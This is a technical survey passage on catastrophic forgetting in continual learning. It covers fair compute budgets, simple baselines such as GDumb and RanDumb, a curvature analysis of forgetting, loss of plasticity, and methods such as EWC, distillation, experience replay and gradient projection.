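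It is less clear whether a smaller gap reduces final forgetting. *STABLE* reports much better retention and treats instability at the task switch as a major source of forgetting. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also reports a smaller gap, but no improvement in final performance. Its network had all the old data throughout training, which may explain the difference, since it could relearn whatever it lost. A network without that data may lose it permanently.

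### Equal budgets

A method that stores more examples or takes more training steps will usually score higher, so a comparison is only fair if every method has the same resources. Limiting methods to seeing each example once does not ensure this. On one benchmark in *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), plain training took 105 seconds, while gradient episodic memory, which also sees each new example once, took 5,238 seconds because it solves an additional optimisation problem during its updates.

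Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *CLA*, proposed counting the images that go through the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradient. They study networks that learn from unlabelled images by comparing two altered copies, or views, of each one. Their measure, cumulative backward passes (CBP), is

$$\text{CBP} = n_v \times n_{\text{steps}} \times b, \qquad n_{\text{steps}} = n_p \times \frac{N}{b_s}$$

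where $n_v$ is the number of views, $b$ the number of images in each training batch, $N$ the number of images in the stream, $b_s$ the number that arrive at a time and $n_p$ the number of training steps on each arrival.

In one experiment, the stream held 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The images arrived ten at a time, and the network took three steps on each group, for a total of 3 × 45,000 / 10 = 13,500 steps. Each batch combined the ten new images with 128 replayed ones. The budget, which is twice the number of steps times the batch size, was 2 × 13,500 × 138, or about 3.7 million. A smaller budget of 270,000 allowed either three steps per group on the ten new images alone or one step per group on a batch of 30 that included replayed images. Using the same budget for both makes it fair to compare methods with and without replay.

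Joint training is a reliable ceiling only when it has enough computation to make use of all its data. Cignoni and colleagues gave joint training the same 3.7 million passes as simple replay on the changing stream. A linear probe of the resulting encoders scored 39.9% for joint training and 41.5% for replay. With twice as many steps per arrival, joint training overtook every continual method. *CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026) used the same budget with a different technique for learning from unlabelled images, and there joint training reached 50.5%, compared with 44.1% for the best continual method. The probe's floor is also higher than one might expect, since an encoder with random weights scored 15.4%.

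Cumulative backward passes leave out some computation, such as extra forward passes, and don't measure storage. Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a fair comparison also has to fix memory, and they allowed every method 2,500 stored images. One earlier clustering method, PCMC, could not meet these conditions because its memory grows without limit and it repeatedly retrains on everything stored there, so they included its scores only as a rough indication.

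### Baselines that embarrassed complex methods

A careful comparison of continual learning methods can still mislead if none of them beats a trivial baseline. Prabhu and colleagues built GDumb to test for this. As the stream arrives, GDumb only stores examples in a fixed-size memory, keeping the classes balanced by discarding an example from the largest class whenever a smaller class needs space. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone.

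With 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 49.3% for the best competing replay method and 17.5% for gradient episodic memory. All of the competitors had trained on the whole stream, so what they learned from the images they did not store helped less than training from scratch on the stored ones. GDumb trained in 60 seconds on a slower graphics card than the one used for the 5,238-second result above, but it must retrain whenever the memory has changed and someone needs an up-to-date prediction.

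GDumb can do worse than methods that train on the whole stream. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, it reached 24.1% accuracy, while BiC, which could go through each task's data many times, reached 46.9%. Twenty images per class are too few to train a good network from scratch, so the data GDumb did not store was valuable here. GDumb also cannot be used where old data must not be kept, because it needs stored examples.

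Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed a different component, the trained encoder. Their method, RanDumb, also stores no examples. It multiplies the pixel values by fixed random numbers and takes sines and cosines of the results, which turns each image into about 25,000 features. It then keeps a running average of the features for each class and a single matrix of how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, after correcting for that variation. The averages are the same whatever order the images arrive in, so sorting the stream by class doesn't reduce accuracy.

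The table gives final accuracies when classes arrive one at a time and the learner sees each image once. PEC was the best of the earlier methods.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 500 | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| Joint training, one pass | all | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% |

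RanDumb beat PEC on two of the three datasets and matched joint training on MNIST. Its scores on the photographs are still poor, and its fixed encoder cannot improve with experience. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that if random features recover most of what joint training achieves, these benchmarks may be too restrictive to show whether a network can learn good features continually.

Similar baselines have done well with pretrained encoders. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) keeps such an encoder fixed and classifies each new image by looking up the most similar earlier ones. This method beat the existing online methods by a wide margin with much less computation. *DuoCL* trains its encoder alongside a fast classifier and compares this with updating only the classifier. Training the encoder added at most about three percentage points in class-incremental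 tests.

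## Why networks trained by gradient descent forget

In the 1980s, psychologists used small neural networks, called connectionist models, to explain how human memory might work. They knew that training a network on new material would disturb what it had already learned, because the same weights hold both, but many expected the disturbance to be mild. Van de Ven and colleagues cite a 1986 suggestion by Hinton and co-workers that a new task changes many weights by small amounts, and that their effects on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out.

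### The first experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the effects don't cancel out. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two, without further practice on the ones. Its accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five learning trials, 1% after ten, and zero after 15.

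McCloskey and Cohen also compared networks with people. In an older psychology experiment, volunteers memorised nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the old pairs. A network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar problem forgot its old pairs abruptly, and they described this forgetting as catastrophic.

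Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in recognition tests, where a person studies a series of items and later picks them out from items they haven't seen. Ratcliff's networks studied the items one after another and rapidly forgot even those they had learned well. Learning also didn't steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. Ratcliff tried several remedies, including giving the network some knowledge in advance and adding a signal for the context, but none solved the problems.

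These tests counted an answer as forgotten if the network could no longer produce it. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Relearning was often very quick, so some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights. According to French, later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow.

### What a training step does to the old loss

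The damage from training on new data follows from the update rule. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the average loss on the old data and $L_{\text{new}}$ the average loss on the new data. A step of gradient descent on the new data alone changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$. If the step is small, the change in the old loss is approximately the slope for each weight times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights:

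$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, a training step on the new data lowers the loss on both tasks. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on the old task, which is called interference. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the direction of individual training steps with the direction that raises the loss on old images. The steps that changed the network's answers most on the new task also tended to align most closely with that direction.

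But if the network has just finished training on the old data, its weights are near a minimum of the old loss, where all the slopes are close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero too, and the formula predicts almost no forgetting. The damage comes from the curvature of the old loss, which is how fast its slopes change as the weights move. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights, and $H$ (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, then

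$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H \, \Delta$$

The loss on an old task increases with the square of the weights' distance from that task's minimum. A hundred equal steps in the same direction therefore increase the loss about 10,000 times as much as one step. The first step away from the minimum does almost no harm, but later steps do much more, which contributes to the stability gap.

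Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact version of this formula for changes of any size. It replaces $H$ with a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones, and adds a slope term for cases where the old training had not finished. The formula depends only on where the weights end up, so it applies however the updates were computed. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to compare ordinary gradient descent with methods that estimate the slopes by making trial changes to the weights.

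It also follows that an update does not harm performance on the old task if the old loss is completely flat along the direction in which the weights move. Störk shows that for an output layer on top of a frozen encoder, these flat directions are exactly those in which the features of the old examples have no component.

### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show all of this. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and its loss is half the squared error. The old task is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1. If the weights start at (0, 0), gradient descent moves them to (1, 0). The second weight doesn't change because its input is zero, so it has no effect on the prediction.

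The new task is the input (1, 1) with a target of 0, but the model predicts 1. Because both inputs are 1, each gradient step lowers the two weights by the same amount. Training stops when the weights add up to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). By then, the prediction for the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The curvature formula gives the same result. Both weights moved by −0.5, but the old loss curves only along the first, with a curvature of 1, so the damage is ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. This equals half the square of the model's new error on the old input, which is 0.5.

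The model could have learned the new example without forgetting the old one, because the weights (1, −1) give 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one. Reaching them would have meant changing only the second weight, which the old input doesn't use, but gradient descent on the new example changes both weights by the same amount. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain that in linear models with more weights than training examples, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Here it started at (1, 0) and ended at (0.5, −0.5), about 0.7 away, while (1, −1) is 1 away.

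Training on the old task again moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and another round on the new task moves them to (0.75, −0.75), where the old prediction is 0.75. Each repetition of this cycle halves the remaining error, so the weights can get as close to (1, −1) as we like. Shuffled training does much the same thing, but switches between the tasks after every small step.

Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting can be much worse with many tasks. They constructed sequences where one set of weights solves every task, but a model that sees each task once forgets almost everything. If the tasks instead repeat in a cycle or come in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero as training continues. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) showed that random order alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in linear models whose tasks have a common solution, even if no task repeats, as long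 as the sequence is long enough. Real streams rarely come in random order, though. News, for example, arrives in chronological order.

### Why the damage is so large in deep networks

A large network has millions of weights, and the loss on old tasks is nearly flat along most directions. If an update for a new task pointed in a random direction, it would do little harm, as Hinton and co-workers had supposed.

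Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network on one task and found the directions in which the loss on that task curved most sharply. They then trained the network on a new task and calculated how much of the total update lay along these directions. The sharpest 0.06% of directions contained nearly 10% of the update, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. Random changes to the weights caused negligible forgetting, and the alignment with sharp directions multiplied the damage about a thousandfold. This alignment occurred even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

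The alignment did not depend on the two tasks having similar data, so Peng and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Training on the old task tends to produce low-rank matrices, which pass on a few directions strongly and suppress the rest. The gradient for the new task passes back through the same matrices, so it also becomes concentrated in a few directions, largely the ones that matter most for the old task.

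Peng and colleagues derived this result for the first step of new training in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without the nonlinear operations between layers of ordinary networks. The alignment is weakest in a single layer, increases sharply with two, and keeps growing with depth. The two-weight example has only one layer, so it shows how forgetting occurs but understates how severe it can be in a deep network.

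Forgetting also depends on the shape of the old task's minimum. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argued that a network forgets less if its first task ends in a wide, flat minimum, because the same change in the weights then raises the old loss less. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) objected that this is only part of the explanation, because forgetting still varied significantly with the choice of second task when the first task stayed the same. Both observations fit the formula, in which $H$ comes from the old task and $\Delta$ from training on the new one.

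*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more direct evidence that flatness helps. It compared a standard optimiser with one that searches for weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed. When the networks were later trained to the same performance on new data, those from the second optimiser forgot less. Their loss on the original data had been similar or slightly worse before this later training, so a better starting point does not explain the difference.

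### Which parts of the network forget

French traced the problem to overlapping representations. Each unit in a layer produces one of the layer's output numbers. In an ordinary layer, the slope for a weight is the activity of the unit it comes from, multiplied by an error signal at the unit it leads to. If a unit outputs zero for an input, learning that input does not change the weights leading out of the unit. Suppose each image activates 200 of a layer's 400 units at random. Two images then share about 100 active units, and learning one changes many weights that the other uses. If each image activated only 20 units, two images would share about one.

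To limit the overlap between representations, French proposed an extra training step that strengthens the most active units and weakens the others. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learned from one input to similar inputs. French notes that networks with sparse representations generalise less well and are worse at telling inputs apart.

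Training a deep network on new data also changes its encoder, so an old image no longer produces the same features. The output weights still fit the old features, so the network's answers for old images get worse even if those weights haven't changed. This caused the forgetting in the task-incremental version of the digit stream, where each pair of digits has its own output units.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, investigated which layers of the encoder cause forgetting. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, with separate output units for each, and trained three types of image classifier on one task and then the other. They then compared each layer's response to the images before and after the second task. The responses barely changed in layers near the input but changed considerably in layers near the output.

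This doesn't show that the later layers caused the forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also changed the layers directly. When they froze the earliest layers during the second task, the network still learned that task almost as well, so it had little need to change them. When they reset the later layers to their values from the end of the first task, accuracy on the first task rose significantly. Resetting the same number of early layers helped much less. They also found that a replay method and a regularisation method both worked mainly by keeping the later layers stable. But a large change in a layer doesn't always cause forgetting. One method they describe changes the later layers a great deal but preserves the network's old answers, because the changes are in directions the old task does not use.

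The output layer also causes forgetting in class-incremental learning, where all the classes compete. The network converts its ten scores into probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_9$. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of digit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct digit and $p_k$ if it isn't. Each training image therefore raises the score of its own digit and lowers all the others. In shuffled data, every digit is sometimes the correct one, so these effects balance. Once a stream has reached 8 and 9, every image lowers the scores for 0 to 7 and none raises them.

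Suppose the first 8 arrives and the network gives a probability of 0.90 to digit 3 and 0.01 to digit 8. The slopes are 0.90 and −0.99, so the step lowers the score for 3 and raises the score for 8. After many such steps, 8 and 9 get the highest scores for almost any image, even if the encoder still separates a 0 from a 1 well. This explains why the network's accuracy on the digit stream is about 20%. A small replay store weakens this bias toward new classes but does not remove it, because the store holds only twenty images of an old class, while a new class has hundreds. BiC, the replay method that beat GDumb on CIFAR-100, corrects the scores of the new classes with only two numbers, a scale and a shift.

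### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Similarity between tasks could plausibly increase or reduce forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues first found that it reduces forgetting. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task used another pair of objects than when it used a pair of animals.

They then trained a network first on four classes at once, two animals and two objects, and then on a second task with two new classes. This time, the network lost more accuracy on the old classes that resembled the new ones. When the new classes were objects, for example, it lost more on the old objects than on the old animals.

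They argue that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, and that similarity depends on both the images and how the network represents them. In the first experiment, the network had never needed to distinguish animals from objects, so it represented them in much the same way, and the animals became a task of intermediate similarity. In the second, the network had learned to separate the two groups, so the new objects had little effect on what it had learned about the old animals. Two further tests supported this explanation. Adding an "other" category of varied images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, could reduce forgetting. And when they varied how much the second task differed from the first by blending images from the two, forgetting was most severe in the middle of the range.

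Linear models show the same pattern. If each task has one input, and the two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, then the squared error on the old task after the model trains once on each task is proportional to $\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$. The error is zero if the inputs point in the same direction or are at right angles, and largest at 45 degrees, which is the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the example above.

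But when tasks return many times, Evron and colleagues found that nearly identical tasks cause the most forgetting, because each return corrects only a small part of the error. For tasks 45 degrees apart, the factor in their formula falls from 0.25 after one round to about one millionth after ten. At 10 degrees, it starts at 0.029 and is still 0.017 after ten rounds. Whether similar tasks increase or reduce forgetting therefore depends on how often they return.

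### Larger and pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used fairly small networks that started from random weights, but networks that start with broad knowledge seem to forget less. French describes an early example from 1993, in which McRae and Hetherington pretrained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. The network then learned new examples without catastrophic interference, probably because they resembled ones it had already seen.

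Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks were much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch. This resistance increased with network size and the amount of pretraining data. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, also forget much less.

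Later studies support the benefit of pretraining more clearly than the benefit of size. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) extends the finding about pretraining to models that control robots. The results on size come mostly from further training of language models, and they conflict. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. But *RL's Razor* found that larger models started out better and then lost as much prior ability as small ones for the same gain on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though small models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

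These studies measured different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. A large model that starts out better than a small one can still be better after further training, even if both lose the same amount. Testing whether size protects against forgetting requires comparing models that do equally well on the new task, as *RL's Razor* did. Given its results, relying on size alone seems unwise.

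### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, each of which required it to tell two classes of images apart, and measured its accuracy on each task after training on it. Forgetting couldn't directly affect this score because they never tested the network on earlier pairs. Accuracy was 89% on an early task but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model.

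In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time while keeping all the earlier images. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same data. The continually trained network did better at first but gradually fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was about five percentage points lower.

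They found that networks that had lost plasticity had developed more dead units, which output zero for every example. This can happen in the many networks whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. The gradients for a dead unit's incoming weights are all zero, so gradient descent usually cannot revive it. The networks' weights had also grown, so a step of the same size changed them proportionally less. The units' outputs had become more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least-used units, and it maintained plasticity throughout their experiments.

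Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that several independent mechanisms contribute to plasticity loss, so fixing only one is not always enough. Two common techniques worked well together across their tests: layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

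Preventing forgetting does not prevent loss of plasticity. In the experiment with 100 classes, the network could train on every old image, which is the most complete form of replay possible, and it still lost some of its ability to learn.

Preventing loss of plasticity doesn't prevent forgetting either. Resetting unused units keeps a network able to learn, but training on new data still changes the weights that old tasks depend on. A network could score 89% on every new pair of classes indefinitely and still fail on all the earlier pairs. The simplest way to preserve plasticity is to start again from random weights before each task, but that erases everything the network has learned.

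Some methods that protect against forgetting make new tasks harder to learn. Störk considers methods that reserve the directions each old task uses and allow new learning only in the remaining ones. If the encoder produces 400 features and each task uses 40 separate directions, ten tasks use up every direction, and the output layer can learn an eleventh task only by reusing directions that earlier tasks depend on. Störk's own method shares a direction when the old and new tasks agree on it and protects it when they conflict, so the directions run out more slowly. When conflicting tasks overlap, the method protects the old task and learns less of the new one. Störk argues that this is the better choice because the network can still learn the new task later.

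## Replay and regularisation

Replay and regularisation both add something to the loss on the new data to stand in for the old tasks.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights, so a solution to the new task probably lies close to the old weights. To find it, EWC attaches a kind of spring to each weight. The spring pulls the weight back towards its old value, and it is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task:

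$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, $F_i$ is its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. EWC measures importance with the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

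To compute the importance of weight $i$, we show the trained network an old image $x$. For each possible label $y$, we calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability changes as weight $i$ changes, and square the result. We average these squares over the labels, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it, and then over the images. A weight is important if a small change to it would change the network's predictions a lot.

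Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information matches the curvature. EWC's penalty is therefore the curvature formula for forgetting, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$, without the terms that involve two different weights.

In the two-weight example, the old task left the weights at (1, 0), and training on the new input (1, 1) with target 0 then moved them to (0.5, −0.5). For a squared-error model like this one, $F_i$ is the average square of input $i$. The old input was (1, 0), so the first weight has an importance of 1 and the second has none. EWC minimises

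$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta_1-1)^2$$

Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so EWC finds the solution that plain gradient descent missed, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted digits, where each task rearranges the pixels of every MNIST image in a different fixed random order. A network with plain training forgot the earlier tasks, while one trained with EWC learned many in a row with only a modest rise in errors. A penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the first task better than plain training, but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) found that this kind of penalty performed much better when its strength was tuned separately for each group of weights. It then came within about 2% of joint training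 after ten tasks, which suggests that permuted digits are a fairly easy test for weight penalties.

### What the diagonal leaves out

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one entry for each weight. The rest of the matrix describes how pairs of weights interact, and ignoring it can be costly. Suppose that the old input is (1, 1) with target 1, and that training has left the weights at (0.5, 0.5). The new input is (1, 0) with target 0. Each weight multiplied a 1 in the old input, so both have an importance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC minimises

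$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2-0.5)^2$$

and ends at (0.25, 0.5). It predicts 0.75 for the old input, which should be 1, and 0.25 for the new one, which should be 0. Yet the weights (0, 1) fit both examples exactly.

The old prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, so the model could lower the first and raise the second by the same amount without forgetting anything. EWC penalises both changes. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the errors on the two tasks always add up to 0.5 and $\lambda$ only changes how that total is split. With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$, and training would reach (0, 1).

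Heckel proved more generally that, for linear models with squared loss, a penalty of strength 1 with the full matrix gives exactly the same result as training on all the data, because the penalty has the same shape as the old loss. However, the full matrix is hard to store. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 400 units has about 480,000 weights, so its full matrix would have some 230 billion entries and take up more than 900 GB at four bytes per entry, while the whole MNIST training set takes up 47 MB.

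*Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization* (2021) examined a network's Fisher matrix after four tasks and found that neither the diagonal nor small blocks along it approximated the matrix well. Both that paper and Heckel's propose storing a sketch, which uses random numbers to compress the matrix while keeping some of the interactions between weights. Heckel's sketches used 100 numbers per weight for each task, so this compromise is practical only for small models.

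### Other ways to estimate importance

Researchers have often calculated the Fisher information with shortcuts. The most common is to use only the correct label of each image, which gives the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with the model told which task each image came from. The exact calculation reached 84.9% accuracy, the empirical Fisher 83.3% and training without EWC 69.5%. The exact calculation on only 500 old images reached 84.6% and took hardly longer than the fastest shortcut. On the digits, all versions did equally well with their best $\lambda$, but some needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than others, so a value copied from another paper may not work.

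The empirical Fisher also becomes too small on examples that the network has learned well. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the squared slope for that class's score is 0.25. At 0.99, it is only 0.0001, while the exact version shrinks only to about 0.01. The two-weight model fits its old example perfectly, so its empirical Fisher is zero for both weights, and EWC would protect neither.

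*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) corrects this by reversing the sign of every score when calculating importance. A confidently correct prediction then looks confidently wrong, so the weights behind it receive large slopes. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead divides out the size of each example's slope, which also works for tasks other than classification. The method raised accuracy on the image dataset ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC.

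Two other methods use the same quadratic penalty but estimate importance differently. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) estimates it during training. At every step, it multiplies each weight's slope by the distance the weight moves, which approximates how much that weight lowered the loss. It sums these contributions and divides the total by the square of the weight's overall change. In the first two-weight example, the first weight accounts for the whole fall in the old loss and the second never moved, so SI also protects only the first.

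Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures a weight's importance by how much the length of the network's output vector changes when the weight changes. This doesn't require labels, and the importance doesn't vanish when predictions are confident. However, Liu and Chang found that a class with a large negative score contributes a lot to the length of the vector but has almost no effect on the prediction, so MAS protects weights that don't matter.

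### Learning without Forgetting

Weight penalties protect a network's behaviour indirectly, and it is hard to work out how each weight affects that behaviour. Learning without Forgetting protects the network's outputs instead. It saves a copy of the network before a new task and runs the new images through the copy. The network is then trained to predict the new labels and to reproduce the copy's outputs for the old classes. For example, it may have to keep giving an image of a 2 the same probabilities of being a 0 or a 1 as the copy does. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

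The method usually softens the probabilities by dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them. Scores of 4 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. With $T = 2$, they give 0.88 and 0.12, so the less likely class has more influence on training. If $\tilde{y}_c$ is the copy's softened probability for class $c$ and $p^T_c$ is the new network's, the additional loss is

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -T^2 \sum_c \tilde{y}_c \log p^T_c$$

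Learning without Forgetting needs no old images, but it depends on the new images being similar enough to the old ones for the old network's outputs on them to reflect what it learned. This condition holds when all the tasks consist of natural photographs. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a network learned two halves of CIFAR-10 in turn, with the task identity given. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 91.4% to 90.8% with Learning without Forgetting, and from 93.4% to 85.6% with DER++, a replay method. But on permuted digits, where the images of different tasks have almost nothing in common, van de Ven and Tolias found that Learning without Forgetting scored 69.8% with the task identity given, compared with 81.8% for training with no protection against forgetting.

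### Experience replay

Experience replay keeps a small buffer of old examples and mixes them into training. Reservoir sampling is a simple way to fill the buffer. If the buffer has $M$ slots, the first $M$ examples fill it. For each later example $t$, the learner draws a random integer from 1 to $t$. If the integer is at most $M$, the new example replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise, the learner discards the new example.

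At any moment, each example seen so far then has the same chance, $M/t$, of being in the buffer. The new example enters with this probability by design. An older example was in the buffer with probability $M/(t-1)$ and loses its place with probability $1/t$, so its chance is now

$$\frac{M}{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{M}{t}$$

The learner doesn't need to know how long the stream is or where one task ends and the next begins. However, the buffer reproduces any imbalance in the stream. If a class makes up one example in a thousand, a buffer of 200 examples will contain none from that class about 82% of the time.

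At each training step, the learner takes a batch of new examples, draws a batch from the buffer, and reduces the sum of the losses on the two batches. This counteracts the output layer's bias towards new classes. In both two-weight examples, training on the old and new inputs together leads to the weights that fit both.

The weakness of replay is that it repeats the same stored examples many times. With 200 stored images, 2,000 steps per task and 128 replayed images per step, the network trains on each stored image about 1,280 times per task. It may memorise these images without keeping the general skill.

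Dark Experience Replay (DER) gets more information out of each stored image. When an image enters the buffer, DER also stores the scores $z$ that the network gives it at that moment. It later penalises the network for departing from them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha \,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim \text{buffer}} \left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's current output and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The label for an image of a 7 gives only its class, while the scores also record that it looks somewhat like a 1. DER++ trains on the stored labels as well. Both methods combine replay with distillation without needing a copy of the old network.

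DER and weight penalties don't always combine well. In *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025), DER++ reached between 40.4% and 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, depending on the size of its buffer. Adding EWC, a weight penalty, lowered this to between 17.6% and 22.8%.

### Generated examples

Generative replay replaces the buffer with a second network, a generator, that learns to produce images like those in the stream. When a new task begins, the learner saves copies of the generator and the classifier. The old generator produces images, the old classifier labels them, and the current networks train on these together with the new data. The generator needs replay as well because it would otherwise forget earlier tasks.

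Generative replay avoids storing raw images, though a generator that reproduces its training images too closely would raise the same privacy concerns. It doesn't necessarily save space, since the generator in van de Ven and Tolias's digit experiments had about a million weights, which take up as much space as some 5,000 digit images. Van de Ven and colleagues add that good generators are difficult to train incrementally or on complex data. Generating the network's internal features instead of whole images can help, but it requires some pretraining.

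### Gradient projection

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses stored examples to correct the direction of each step. Let $g$ be the gradient on the new batch and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples of an earlier task $k$. If their dot product is negative, the step interferes with task $k$. GEM looks for the direction closest to $g$ that avoids this for every earlier task:

$$\min_{\tilde{g}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde{g}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{g}\cdot g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k < t$$

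This requires a gradient for every earlier task at every step, as well as the solution to the small optimisation problem, which makes GEM slow. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) replaces all the conditions with a single one. It computes one gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, on a random batch from the whole memory. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, it uses

$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

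and otherwise it leaves $g$ unchanged.

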